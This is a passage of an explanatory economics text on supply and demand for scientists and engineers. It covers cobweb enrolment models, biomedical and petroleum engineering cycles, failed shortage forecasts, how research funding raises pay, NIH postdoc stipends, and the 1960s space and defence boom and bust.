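Majumdar and Shimmotsu (2006), in *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, applied Ryoo and Rosen's framework to Canadian scientists and engineers and found that the data supported it. They estimated that after a permanent increase in R&D spending, the market would cover 80 per cent of the distance to its new equilibrium in two to eight years, on top of the four years it takes to earn a degree. After a one-time increase, the number of science graduates would rise at first, then fall below its normal level and stay there for a long time.

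The fall happens even though the students in that calculation have rational expectations. The extra graduates stay in the workforce after the money has gone and compete with later classes for many years, so fewer students find the field worth entering. In the accelerator model, by contrast, intake drops when a surge ends, but not below its original level.

### Biomedical doctorates

In *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (2013), Margaret Blume-Kohout and John Clack tested whether American students' entry into biomedical graduate programs followed biomedical scientists' pay in the year of enrolment or their pay six years later. Both were relative to what biology and chemistry graduates could earn in other jobs. They measured entry as the number of new full-time graduate students in biomedicine divided by the number of bachelor's degrees awarded in biology and chemistry the spring before.

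A 1 per cent rise in current pay was associated with about 3.4 per cent more new biomedical students, close to the 2.5 to 4.5 per cent that the researchers cite for engineers. The estimated effect of pay six years later was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that biomedical students may have cobweb expectations, meaning that they assume current pay will last.

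The evidence is thin, however. Each estimate used only eight yearly observations. Blume-Kohout and Clack used past R&D spending by drug companies as their instrument, but it predicted pay poorly in the two forward-looking versions, which scored 6.9 and 4.7 on the standard test of an instrument's strength. Economists usually want a score of at least 10. The equation behind the 3.4 figure scored 23.7, but its estimate for the effect of last year's entry on this year's is 1.55, which implies that any rise in enrolment would keep growing without limit.

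A larger objection is that the data cover a single surge. Rapid growth in the NIH budget ended after 2003, and a recession followed in 2008. Students who made a sensible forecast in 2000 would have been wrong about both, so this test cannot distinguish them from students who made no forecast. The result is good evidence that students did not foresee the end of the NIH doubling, but weaker evidence that they did not try to forecast.

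Blume-Kohout and Clack also found that each additional student funded by NIH was associated with about one additional new student that year, after allowing for changes in pay. The estimate was almost the same in the cobweb and forward-looking versions of their model, so it depends little on which assumption they made about students' expectations.

The extra entrants did not produce a matching number of doctorates. When the share of students with NIH support at entry rose by 1 per cent, the number of doctorates six years later, relative to the number of students who had started, was nearly 2 per cent lower. Blume-Kohout and Clack suggest that departments admitted some students who were less likely to finish. Others may have left for jobs, or taken longer because there was money to keep them in the laboratory. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there are only five observations,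 but drop-outs and delays would shrink the later surplus of graduates or spread it over more years.

Even a large rise in enrolment takes time to affect pay. During the study period, American universities awarded an average of 8,340 biomedical doctorates a year, about 3 per cent of the 280,568 people in biomedical occupations. Suppose that pay rose by 10 per cent, 34 per cent more students enrolled, and all the extra students finished. The extra graduates each year would equal about 1 per cent of the workforce. Blume-Kohout and Clack estimate that a 10 per cent larger workforce lowers pay by 7.5 per cent, so each year's extra graduates would reduce pay by about 0.75 per cent. The pay gain would disappear over a decade or so, a much gentler change than the swings in the simple cobweb model.

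### Petroleum engineers

American petroleum engineering went through a boom and a bust between 2003 and 2015, and the degree was short enough that students drawn in by the boom graduated into the bust. According to Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018), in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, the boom began because oil companies had hired heavily in the 1970s and 1980s and very little afterwards, and the engineers from that generation were about to retire. The oil price then spiked in 2008, and companies began looking for new fields. Starting pay, in 2014 dollars, rose from $73,711 in 2008 to $91,275 in 2009 and peaked at $99,111 in 2013.

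Universities awarded 252 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2003 and 1,030 in 2011. The early growth came almost entirely from American citizens and permanent residents. Over the decade to 2013, the workforce grew from around 20,000 to around 35,000. Lynn and colleagues estimate that for each 1 per cent rise in pay, the number of engineers rose by 2.4 per cent in one government survey and 5.7 per cent in another. They warn that these estimates are imprecise and that a small profession can grow quickly more easily than a large one.

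Lynn and colleagues present this as a textbook response to higher salaries. The timing suggests that some students also looked ahead. Most of those who graduated between 2008 and 2011 would have started their degrees between 2004 and 2007, when starting pay was almost flat in real terms. It was $73,029 in 2003 and $75,598 in 2005. Job openings had exceeded the number of graduates since about 2002, and the coming retirements were common knowledge in the industry. However, some students transferred from other subjects in their second or third year, so they could have been responding to later salaries.

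The number of first-year students rose by 55 per cent, from 1,388 in autumn 2011 to 2,153 in autumn 2012. In 2013 a serving and a former department head at Texas A&M University warned that the job market might not grow as fast as enrolment. Oil prices fell sharply in 2014, and companies announced large job cuts. Students who had enrolled in 2011 graduated in 2015. In a survey by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, two-thirds of the class of 2015 had found jobs in oil and gas, compared with 95 per cent in 2014.

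The bust came from the fall in oil prices, which few people predicted. The cobweb accounts for the size of the class that graduated into it. Universities also reacted late. Mississippi State University reopened its petroleum engineering programme in 2014 after a gap of 19 years, expected 25 students, and had 67 by autumn 2015. Three of the four department heads who answered a survey by Lynn and colleagues that year thought universities had built too much capacity.

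### Why doctorates fit less well

Engineers, teachers and petroleum graduates need only a first degree, and most work for employers that don't help pay for their studies. A doctorate differs on both counts. By the (βρ)^k rule, a surge that fades by a fifth a year has a factor of only 0.20 after six years of graduate school. Prospective biomedical students who understood this would give little weight to current salaries, yet Blume-Kohout and Clack found that biomedical students responded to them about as strongly as engineers did.

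Research grants help to explain the difference. They pay for graduate students, so more grant money can create demand for students that is unrelated to later demand for PhD holders, as the National Academies note. Students receive the stipend during training, so (βρ)^k does not reduce its value. Accepting a funded place can therefore be reasonable even for a student who expects a poor job market. Because past NIH spending affected enrolment directly, Blume-Kohout and Clack could not use it as an instrument to separate cause from effect, the way Ryoo and Rosen had used defence spending.

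Participants in the 1998 workshop gave other reasons for doubt. Because the cycles are long, students most need to know when demand will turn, but official data show a turning point only years later. The average salary is also a poor guide to a research career, in which a few people get permanent posts and make discoveries and many do not. Students who overrate their own chances will keep enrolling even when they know that typical pay is low. Finally, models that count only enrolments and graduates leave out postdocs, who are already qualified and can fill new posts quickly until the pool runs out. The same pool can absorb graduates when permanent jobs are scarce, which hides a surplus from later students.

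### Official forecasts

Government forecasts may not help students foresee demand, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' record in petroleum engineering shows. Lynn and colleagues record that the bureau forecast falling employment in every edition of its *Occupational Outlook* from 2002 to 2008, reasoning that companies had already explored most of the country's oil-producing areas, but employment rose. In the 2014–15 edition, it forecast growth of 26 per cent between 2012 and 2022, just as employment was falling from 38,500 to 35,100. It cut the forecast to 10 per cent in the next edition. The bureau made the same mistake as the students in the cobweb model, which was to project recent conditions into the future.

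The best-known failed forecast covered science as a whole. In the late 1980s the National Science Foundation's *The Pipeline for Scientific and Technical Personnel* predicted shortages of natural scientists and engineers from the late 1990s. For 30 years, between 3.7 and 4.3 per cent of Americans aged 22 had earned a bachelor's degree in these fields each year. The number of 22-year-olds would shrink until 1996, so if the share stayed near 4 per cent, the number of graduates would shrink too. The agency's policy analysts treated 4 per cent as a ceiling on the share of people able and willing to study science.

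The ceiling depended on the analysts' decision to exclude computer science as a new field. In 1986 degrees in the traditional fields came to 4.3 per cent of 22-year-olds, and the excluded degrees came to another 1.1 per cent. The analysts argued that computing had drawn its students from outside science and engineering. If so, good job prospects could bring more people into technical subjects, and the number of technical students had not reached its limit. The analysts also noted that market forces and minor adjustments by employers had quickly ended earlier shortages, but they argued that demographic decline made this one different.

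The calculation also assumed that the country would keep using scientists and engineers at the existing rate. In the same period, Vetter pointed out in *Supply and Demand for Scientists* that an accurate forecast would have to anticipate both the economy and what the president and Congress would decide about federal spending. A large missile-defence programme would need physicists, for example, while a flat economy would reduce demand for everyone.

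By 1991 the projection had become a cumulative shortage of about 675,000 graduates over two decades, according to *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991). Supporters of science used the figure to argue for more federal spending on education and research, and a congressional committee began investigating whether politics had influenced the projection. Marr (2010) compiled the record of the committee's 8 April 1992 hearing in *Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*.

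Education Week (1994) reported that the subcommittee's chairman, Howard Wolpe, blamed the error partly on people who thought demand for technical workers ought to be higher than it was, and also on a former NSF director's wish for a larger education budget. Peter House, who had led the study, replied that he had described a hypothetical situation and never meant to forecast supply and demand. He conceded under questioning that he had boasted in a book of how widely government, universities and the press had accepted the study's assumptions. By the end of the decade, the National Academies were citing physicists who could not find suitable work in physics and had moved into finance.

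A forecast like this can do more harm than no forecast, because it can lead students to treat a temporary shortage as permanent. The NSF paper put the median time from bachelor's degree to doctorate at eight years. With a factor of about 0.11 for eight years, a student who expected the surge to fade would mostly ignore it. A student who trusted a prediction of lasting shortage would value the career many times more highly.

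Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about future market conditions than students and employers do. A government that pays for most of a field's research could know more, because its spending creates much of the demand. But that advantage lasts only as long as its spending plans do, and Congress decides the NIH budget a year at a time.

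## How much of a sudden research budget goes into higher pay?

The money from a funding surge goes mostly to people already in the field until the students it attracts qualify. A field's payroll is the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay, so if payroll rises by 10 per cent in a year when the number of researchers is fixed, average pay must also rise by 10 per cent.

Economists call the question of who ends up with public money its *incidence*. Here the answer depends on the supply elasticity, written ε (epsilon). When pay rises by 1 per cent, the number of researchers rises by ε per cent and payroll by about 1 + ε per cent. The share of the extra payroll that goes into higher pay is therefore about

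1 / (1 + ε)

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers who earn $100,000 each, and a funder adds $100 million a year to the payroll of $1 billion.

| Supply elasticity | Researchers | Average pay | Spent on raises for existing staff | Spent on new staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $110,000 | $100 million | $0 |
| 0.5 | 10,323 | $106,560 | $66 million | $34 million |
| 2 | 10,656 | $103,230 | $32 million | $68 million |

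The hypothetical engineering field in the first section had these elasticities after three years, ten years and in the long run. A funder who keeps paying therefore gets more researchers for the same money over time.

If salaries take half of a research budget and laboratories split the extra money in the usual proportions, higher pay can absorb at most half of a surge. The rest buys equipment, although at an elasticity of zero there are no additional scientists to use it. Research can still grow a little, because existing scientists can do more of it. Freeman and Van Reenen argued that researchers submit more proposals when an agency offers larger and more numerous grants.

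The funder may not notice that higher pay has absorbed its money, because its own laboratories can still grow by hiring from private firms. Suppose the supply of researchers is fixed at 10,000, and the government and private firms each employ half. The government raises its payroll from $500 million to $600 million, and the firms keep theirs at $500 million. Pay rises from $100,000 to $110,000 everywhere. The government now employs 5,455 researchers and the firms 4,545. Government laboratories have grown by 9 per cent, but all 455 of their recruits came from private firms.

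### Goolsbee's estimate

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that federal research spending in the United States raised the pay of scientists and engineers. He pointed out that most R&D spending is salaries and that the supply of research workers is "quite inelastic". He tested the argument with pay data from the Current Population Survey, a regular government survey of households. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), he covered 1968 to 1994, which includes the cuts after the Moon landings, the defence build-up of the 1980s and the end of the Cold War.

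Goolsbee found that federal R&D spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. Forbes ASAP also reported large effects for mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, saw no such gains. This contrast is the most persuasive evidence that the spending raised pay, because a general rise in demand for technical skills should have raised pay in all these branches.

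The contrast doesn't show which kind of defence spending raised pay. Governments that spend more on weapons research often buy more weapons too, and aircraft factories employ aeronautical engineers, so some of the pay effect that Goolsbee attributed to research may have come from weapons production.

Goolsbee's best-known conclusion is that standard estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Those estimates are based on dollars of research spending, so a pay rise is counted as extra research. An estimate that is 50 per cent too high is one and a half times the true figure, so a third of the measured effect is pay. If the estimate is 30 per cent too high, the share is a little under a quarter. Goolsbee wrote that "a significant fraction" of the money had gone into higher salaries, but Forbes ASAP reported that most of it had.

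Goolsbee also argued that federal spending crowds out private research. When the government hires electrical engineers, a computer manufacturer with no federal contract has to pay its engineers more and can afford less research. Forbes ASAP used this argument against TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies. TechNet wanted the government to double its spending on basic research, and had also lobbied for more visas because its members could not find enough technical staff. If Goolsbee was right, the extra research money would have made those staff more expensive.

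### Counting researchers instead of dollars

Later economists tested the claim by comparing growth in research spending with growth in research employment. Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, did this for 17 mostly rich countries. They found that government subsidies raised business research spending by roughly 20 per cent more than research employment, and took the gap as a sign of higher pay.

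If subsidies raise employment by 10 per cent, spending rises by about 12 per cent. If salaries were the whole budget and the entire gap were higher pay, the supply elasticity would be about 5, and about a sixth of the extra payroll would go into higher pay. If salaries were half the budget and other costs grew in step with staff, the elasticity would be about 2.5 and the share about 30 per cent. These are rough figures, but both shares are much smaller than under a fixed supply, where all the extra payroll would go into higher pay.

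The gap between spending growth and employment growth may have nothing to do with pay. Thomson and Jensen (2010), in *The Effects of Public Subsidies on R&D Employment*, pointed out that it would also appear if firms bought more equipment. They noted that Wolff and Reinthaler had left out tax incentives, which governments often use in place of grants. Instead of measuring spending, Thomson and Jensen counted full-time-equivalent researchers in business, using data for 25 countries from 1980 to 2005.

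Thomson and Jensen found that a 10 per cent fall in the after-tax cost of employing a researcher raised the number of researchers by about 3 per cent. Earlier studies had found that research spending rose by 1.5 to 3 per cent in the short run after a similar tax cut. The number of researchers therefore grew about as much as spending or more, which suggests that not much of the extra spending went into higher pay. The comparison is loose because the studies used different data. Firms may also have relabelled existing staff as researchers to get the tax break, though Thomson and Jensen thought firms were less likely to relabel jobs than expenses.

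Direct government funding had a weaker effect than tax incentives. When government-financed research in business rose by 10 per cent, the number of researchers rose by 0.8 per cent in the same year, but there was no long-run effect. The small response is not surprising, because government money is only part of what firms spend on research, but Thomson and Jensen were puzzled that it did not last. They still concluded that their findings strongly supported both policies. The findings support tax incentives better than direct funding, which is closer to a funding surge.

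Neither study had data on how good the researchers were. If firms use a subsidy to hire better scientists, average pay and the amount of research both rise, but Goolsbee's method would count the whole pay increase as lost. The opposite error is also possible, because a laboratory that expands by hiring beginners lowers its average pay, which can hide raises for everyone else.

### Why studies of single firms disagree

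Many newer studies compare firms that received public money with similar firms that did not. This method is good at isolating what a grant does to a firm but poor at measuring pay across a whole market. In the example of government and private laboratories, both paid $110,000 after the surge, so a comparison would have found no effect on pay and a large effect on employment. Thomson and Jensen made the same criticism.

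Studies of individual firms have still found that pay rises. In *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, Lokshin and Mohnen (2013) examined a Dutch scheme that pays part of the wages of research staff. Using data for 1997 to 2004, they estimated that a 1 per cent increase in the share of the wage covered by the scheme raises research pay by 0.2 per cent in the short run and 0.24 per cent in the long run.

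How much of a new subsidy these figures imply goes to workers depends on how much of wages the scheme already covers. Suppose the covered share rises from 40 to 44 per cent of wages. The government pays an extra 4 per cent of the wage bill and pay rises by 2 per cent, so workers receive about half of the new subsidy. If the covered share rises from 20 to 22 per cent, they receive nearly all of it. The estimate is also sensitive to method. In an earlier version of the study, Lokshin and Mohnen's *Wage effects of R&D tax incentives*, it was 0.1, which would halve the workers' share in both examples. They concluded then that the effect on pay was smaller than the effect on real research, but still sizeable.

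Pay can also rise for reasons other than a shortage of scientists. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviewed about 20 years of studies, including work by Howell and Brown on US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Firms that won grants hired more people and their employees' earnings grew faster, but the raises went to existing staff, and more to those who had been there longer. Howell and Brown suggested that these firms had been short of cash and had underpaid their workers. If so, the raises were closer to overdue wages than to the result of firms competing for staff. In Argentina, Castillo and colleagues found that wages grew faster for employees of subsidised firms, and that firms which later hired these employees performed better. This suggests that some of the higher pay reflected skills the workers had gained.

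The effect on pay also depends on the size of the market. According to Fornaro, a study by Moretti and Wilson found that American states attracted leading biotechnology scientists with research tax credits. A state can recruit from the other 49, so its supply of scientists is much more elastic than the country's. An estimate for one state or firm is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a national government funds a whole field at once.

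Recent studies of whole economies cast doubt on the strongest version of Goolsbee's argument, that government money mostly displaces private research. In 2025 Moretti and colleagues found that military research funding led industries in several rich countries to spend more on research themselves. Some of that extra spending could still have gone to higher pay, because a firm that wants to keep its engineers has to match what the government offers. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2024) found that increases in American civilian research budgets raised the number of researchers, and raised productivity after more than eight years. They found no similar effect for defence research. This is compatible with Goolsbee's finding that the effects on pay were strongest in defence occupations, but the difference between civilian and defence research may instead come from the greater share of basic research in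 civilian budgets.

Fornaro concluded that public money raises total research spending, and that its effects on employment and productivity are positive but less certain. He warned that publication bias may have made the literature look too favourable. Goolsbee's mechanism is well supported for the short run and for national markets with few outside recruits. His figure of 30 to 50 per cent is a reasonable warning for a sudden surge, but the evidence does not justify applying it to a steady programme over decades.

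### NIH postdocs and the official pay scale

In biomedicine, an official scale limits how sharply pay can rise. NIH sets the stipends for postdoctoral fellowships in its National Research Service Award programme, and laboratories widely use the same scale for postdocs on research grants. Those grants supported 62 per cent of postdocs in the United States in 2023, while fellowships and training awards of all kinds supported only 14 per cent (Ginther and Rosenbloom, 2025, *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*). A principal investigator with a new grant usually advertises another post at the standard rate instead of offering more than other laboratories.

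Laboratories could fill those posts during the NIH doubling because they could recruit abroad. Otherwise, a pay scale set too low should have produced vacancies, as wage controls did in the Second World War. American universities face no cap on visas for foreign researchers, and many foreign scientists were willing to come at the going stipend. Supply at that rate was therefore very elastic, and the money mostly went to hiring more people. The number of biomedical and health postdocs has grown by about 30 per cent since 2000, with almost all of that growth in the first decade.

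Postdocs did become somewhat more expensive, because NIH raised its stipend scale faster than prices rose. The first-year stipend peaked in real terms in 2003, the last year of the doubling. Once the budget stopped growing, the stipend's real value fell or stayed flat for about a decade. According to Ginther and Rosenbloom, it has not fallen in real terms since 2013. The scale also rises little with experience. In 2024 a fifth-year postdoc received only 13 per cent more than a first-year postdoc.

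NIH's advisers have recommended higher stipends both when postdocs were plentiful and when they were scarce. In 2012 and 2018, when postdocs were plentiful, the advisers wanted higher pay partly so that laboratories would hire fewer of them. The number of postdocs fell sharply from 2020, and in 2023 the advisers recommended a stipend of $70,000. NIH raised the first-year stipend from $56,484 in 2023 to $62,652 in 2025, an 11 per cent increase that was less than half of what was needed to reach $70,000. US consumer prices rose by roughly 6 per cent over those two years, so the real increase was about 5 per cent.

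This was the dynamic shortage that Arrow and Capron described, except that pay adjusted through a committee rather than the market. Several years passed between the first fall in numbers and the first large raise. Unless grants grow to match, the raise also reduces the number of postdocs a laboratory can support. A laboratory with $1 million for stipends could support nearly 18 first-year postdocs at the 2023 rate and 16 at the 2025 rate.

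### When higher pay is worth the money

For a funder, a pay rise is wasted if it attracts nobody new and goes to researchers who would have done the same work anyway. For the country, most of that money is a transfer from taxpayers to scientists, and the loss is the research that other employers can no longer afford at the higher salaries.

Higher pay can be useful if it persuades students to enter the field and the jobs are still there when they graduate. Freeman's estimates suggest that a lasting rise of 10 per cent eventually brings in 30 to 40 per cent more entrants. But a short surge can pay for the raises and end before those entrants qualify.

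Even when higher pay attracts students, it is expensive, because the funder has to raise everyone's pay to influence the few people who are choosing a career. Goolsbee accepted that research subsidies can draw more people into science but, according to Forbes ASAP, considered raising every scientist's salary a roundabout way to do it. In a field of 10,000 engineers with 500 entrants a year, a permanent raise of $10,000 each would cost $100 million a year. On the assumptions in the previous section, that raise is worth about $86,400 to a student starting a four-year degree. Granting that amount to each of the 500 entrants would offer the same incentive for about $43 million a year. However, the grants would not stop experienced engineers from leaving, and some students would take the money and then choose another career.

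Romer (2001) made a similar criticism of American policy in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, arguing that the government had subsidised the demand for scientists without asking whether the education system could supply them. Direct support for training appears to increase supply. Ginther and Rosenbloom cite a 2025 study by Shvadron and colleagues, which found that 10 per cent more public support for graduate students produces 8 to 9 per cent more doctorates. Higher pay alone could not increase supply that much in the first years of a surge, but the extra scientists still arrive only after they finish their doctorates.

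Higher pay can move qualified researchers quickly from one project to another, which training grants cannot do. A government with an urgent problem may therefore want the crowding out that Goolsbee criticised. Whether the extra pay is worth it depends on what those researchers would otherwise have worked on.

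## What happened to engineers and physicists after the 1960s space and defence boom?

The largest American test of these models began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Over the next decade the federal government paid for missiles, the Moon landings and the education of the people who would design them. Federal research spending rose from about 1 per cent of national output in the mid-1950s to nearly 2 per cent in 1964, and fell back to about 1 per cent by the late 1970s. Many engineers and physicists struggled to find work in the early 1970s. Research budgets explain much of the trouble in physics but less of it in engineering, where a recession and a collapse in airliner orders came at the same time.

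### The alarm over Soviet graduates

Americans were worried about Soviet technical training before Sputnik. In the mid-1950s Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, published tables in which Soviet institutions appeared to produce two to three times as many science and engineering graduates a year as American ones. He warned at length that many Soviet students took their degrees by post, with no laboratory work, and that the two countries' degrees were not equivalent. *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012) describes how newspapers, the CIA and the Defense Department repeated the ratio without these warnings. Hans Bethe, a past president of the American Physical Society, used it in radio talks without knowing how it had been calculated. The ratio also held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined. In physics, DeWitt's tables showed the United States ahead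 by two to one.

Congress responded to Sputnik with the National Defense Education Act of September 1958, which provided about $1 billion for education in fields that mattered to defence. The act funded 7,000 new graduate fellowships in its first four years, or 1,750 a year. American universities had been awarding about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined, so Kaiser describes the act as a 70 per cent increase in the country's capacity to fund graduate students in those fields. His figure compares people starting a doctorate with people finishing one, and some of the fellows would have gone to graduate school without the money, but the increase was still very large for so short a time.

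The targets kept rising, and in December 1962 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee called for 7,500 doctorates a year in the same three fields by 1970, three times the number before the act. The economist Folk (1968) complained in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, a study for NASA, that the panel had never defined a shortage or explained why the country needed the extra doctorates, apart from references to national goals. Universities expanded anyway. The number of American institutions awarding doctorates in physics rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970, so most of the new programmes began producing graduates late in the boom or after it.

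In Britain, physics doctorates grew no faster than doctorates in general in the decade after Sputnik, and in Canada they grew more slowly. This is good evidence that American policy, rather than general excitement about space, drove the post-Sputnik boom in American physics. But the policy sped up growth that had already begun. American physics expanded fastest between 1945 and 1951, when veterans returned from the war and the number of new doctorates doubled every 1.7 years.

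### What the boom did to engineers' pay

Blank and Stigler had found little sign of an engineering shortage, but their figures stopped in the mid-1950s. Folk (1966), in *Starting Salaries of Engineers and Scientists*, used a longer run of data, mostly from an annual survey of what companies planned to pay new graduates. The planned salary for new engineers rose 78 per cent, from $305 a month in 1952 to $542 in 1962, while the planned salary for general business trainees rose 65 per cent, from $271 to $448. New engineers earned 10 per cent more than these trainees in 1955 and 21 per cent more in 1962, so their relative starting pay rose by just under 10 per cent in the seven years around Sputnik.

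That gain was modest for such a large surge, and it came late. Employers had trouble filling engineering jobs throughout the Korean War, from 1950 to 1953, but the engineers' salary premium did not start to grow until 1956. Folk concluded that demand can change a lot before salaries do, as in Arrow and Capron's dynamic shortage.

In his 1968 study, Folk found that engineers' pay had been rising relative to that of wage and salary workers in general since about the Korean War. This met Blank and Stigler's own definition of a shortage, and Folk thought they had "simply published too soon". He could not show the same gain relative to other professions. Aeronautical and electrical engineers were persistently scarce, while chemical, civil, mining and industrial engineers were fairly plentiful. Goolsbee later found much the same division in how federal research spending affected pay.

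Employers who could not match industry's offers lost staff. High schools paid all teachers on a single scale and could not offer mathematicians more, so untrained teachers taught a substantial share of mathematics classes. This was the kind of crowding out Goolsbee described, and it was a problem for a government that wanted more scientists, because the students in those classes included people who would become scientists in the 1970s.

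First-year engineering enrolment fell between 1957 and 1962 while the premium was growing, although the cobweb model suggests it should have risen. Federal fellowships were making science more attractive in the same years, which may account for some of the decline.

### Apollo winds down

NASA's resources doubled and then doubled again between 1961 and 1966, according to the *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976). Costs fell in 1967 and 1968 because the Apollo programme was moving from developing and buying its equipment to flying it. According to *Searching for Order*, a history of the Apollo spacecraft, NASA's administrator, James Webb, had thought that the agency's money and staff would probably peak in 1965 and 1966. Most of the designers and builders had to finish their work before the first astronaut could land, so their jobs were going to end even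 if the programme succeeded.

At the peak, 433,000 people worked on NASA programmes, according to the NASA history *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*: 390,000 in industry, 33,000 in NASA's own centres and 10,000 in universities. By 1969, the year of the first landing, the total had fallen by 190,000. By 1974 it was 126,000, about 70% below the peak.

Contractors' staff bore nearly all of the reduction. *Moonport*, a history of the Kennedy Space Center, reports that the number of people working on Apollo launches fell by half, from 17,000 in 1968 to about 8,500 in mid-1970. The number of NASA civil servants at the centre fell only from 2,920 to 2,880 in the 1970 fiscal year. The centre's director, Kurt Debus, had hoped to cut 20 per cent, largely by not replacing people who left, because contractors there were already losing between 14 and 25 per cent of their staff each year. Two years of departures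 at those rates, with no replacements, would have removed between 26 and 44 per cent, so attrition alone could not explain a fall of half.

### How many engineers lost their jobs?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published unemployment rates for engineers that drew on a survey by the Engineers Joint Council, a federation of professional societies. *Engineering Unemployment*, from the activist magazine Science for the People, reprinted them. The national rates are annual averages.

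| Year | Engineers | All US workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 1968 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| 1969 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 1970 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1971 | 2.9% | 5.9% |

Unemployment among engineers more than tripled in two years, but even in 1971 it was only half the national rate. Science for the People thought the engineering figures were far too low and accused the Nixon administration of choosing a survey that would justify doing nothing.

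The bureau's own figures partly support the magazine. The number of employed engineers fell by 57,000 between 1969 and 1971. An unemployment rate of 2.9 per cent implies that about 34,000 engineers were jobless in 1971, 24,000 more than in 1969. (The magazine printed 24,000 as the 1971 total, which doesn't fit the rate and is probably a misprint.) That leaves 33,000 who had retired, changed occupation or disappeared from the statistics. If all of them had still been looking for engineering jobs, the rate would have been about 5.4 per cent, close to the national figure. The true rate was somewhere between 2.9 and 5.4 per cent, and the total would be higher if it included new graduates who never found an engineering job.

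Unemployment also rose among scientists. Physics Today reported in September 1971 that 2.6 per cent of scientists were unemployed, up from 1.5 per cent in the spring of 1970, according to a National Science Foundation survey. Among physicists the rate had risen from 2.3 to 3.9 per cent. The survey counted people in jobs well below their training as employed, so these figures were a minimum for the share who lacked suitable work.

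### Research cuts, recession and airliners

The timing of the job losses helps to separate their causes. By 1969, NASA's programmes had already shed more than 60 per cent of the jobs they would eventually lose, yet only 0.8 per cent of engineers were unemployed that year. The two figures cover different groups, since many of the people who left NASA's contractors were technicians and production workers. Even so, the economy absorbed most of the Apollo decline with little visible harm to engineers, because the Vietnam War and a boom in jet airliners were creating work elsewhere. Both then weakened, and a recession began at the end of 1969.

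A slump in airliner sales was the main cause of Boeing's layoffs, the most notorious of the period. The company cut its workforce around Seattle from about 100,000 in 1967 to under 40,000 in 1971. Airlines had bought more jets than they could fill, and orders fell sharply while Boeing was still paying to develop the 747. Federal research money also mattered, because Boeing had space and missile contracts and Congress stopped funding its supersonic airliner in 1971.

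These figures don't show exactly how much each cause contributed. They suggest that cuts to public research alone would have raised engineers' unemployment less and more slowly, and that the recession and the fall in aircraft orders turned the rise into a slump. Research budgets probably mattered more for new graduates than for experienced staff, because starting pay closely followed R&D spending in Freeman's equations.

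### Physics runs out of jobs

Physicists depended much more heavily on public money. In 1954 the armed forces supplied 98 per cent of the funds for academic physics research, according to Kaiser's lecture *Cold War Classroom* (2020). Cuts in federal research funding began in about 1967, according to *Physics manpower* (Alpher, Fiske and Porter, 1980), which summarised the findings of an American Physical Society panel. Defense Department auditors had begun to ask whether paying for basic research on campuses gave an adequate return, and student protesters wanted the military off campus. Détente with the Soviet Union and the economic troubles of the early 1970s brought further cuts.

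The job market for physicists worsened before the recession. The panel surveyed junior faculty who had left 17 leading physics departments without tenure and received 273 replies. Of those who left between 1963 and 1965, 73 per cent remembered the job market as good, compared with 45 per cent for 1966–67, 12 per cent for 1968–70 and 2 per cent for 1971–76. These groups were small and their answers, given in 1976, relied on memory, but the American Institute of Physics' job register shows the same decline. Employers on the register outnumbered applicants until the mid-1960s. By 1968 there were nearly four job seekers for every post, and in 1971 there were 1,053 job seekers for 53 posts.

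A ratio of 20 to 1 overstates the job shortage, since fewer than 4 per cent of physicists were unemployed that year. Gruner's *Why There Is a Job Shortage* (Physics Today, June 1970) explained why such figures exaggerate. In uncertain times, universities delay offers and candidates send out more applications. If one university delays choosing an assistant professor, the postdoc who hoped for the job stays put, and the student who hoped for the postdoc's place has to wait too.

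Gruner, who worked at the National Science Foundation, therefore tried to count the jobs, using assumptions that favoured the graduates. He assumed that new doctorate holders would replace every physicist who died or retired, including those without doctorates, and fill every new college teaching post in physics. He also assumed that teaching posts would grow as fast as the government expected student numbers to grow, by 24 per cent in five years.

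| 1968–73 | Number of physicists |
|---|---|
| New doctorates | 6,500 |
| Posts vacated by death or retirement | 1,300 |
| New college teaching posts | 2,400 |
| New doctorate holders who need other jobs | 2,800 |

Gruner allowed that the last figure might be as low as 2,300. Over the previous five years, as federal research budgets grew quickly, jobs for physicists outside teaching had increased by 2,100 to 2,300. Another five years of such growth would therefore have employed just about all the graduates at best, and on his higher figure would have left 500 to 700 of them without work in physics. Some surplus was likely even if federal budgets had kept growing, and the cuts made it much larger.

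The calculation is an example of the accelerator effect. College physics faculties grew by about 3,500 people between 1963 and 1968, from 7,070 to 10,575. Gruner expected them to add only 2,400 in the next five years, so the number of new teaching posts would fall by about a third even though faculties were still growing. Deaths and retirements would open few posts, because most physicists had trained recently, during the boom, and were still young. Gruner expected only about 650 of the 14,311 with doctorates on a national register to die or retire in five years, less than 1 per cent a year.

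In 1965 Allan Cartter, later chancellor of New York University, projected that the sellers' market for college teachers would disappear in the early 1970s, and asked whether the country should encourage more institutions to offer doctorates. His warning had little effect. According to Optica's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*, a 1964 report predicted a crisis in American physics by 1970. The report expected a shortage of physicists, but the crisis that arrived on time, as Kaiser noted, was a shortage of jobs.

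### Why so many students had chosen physics

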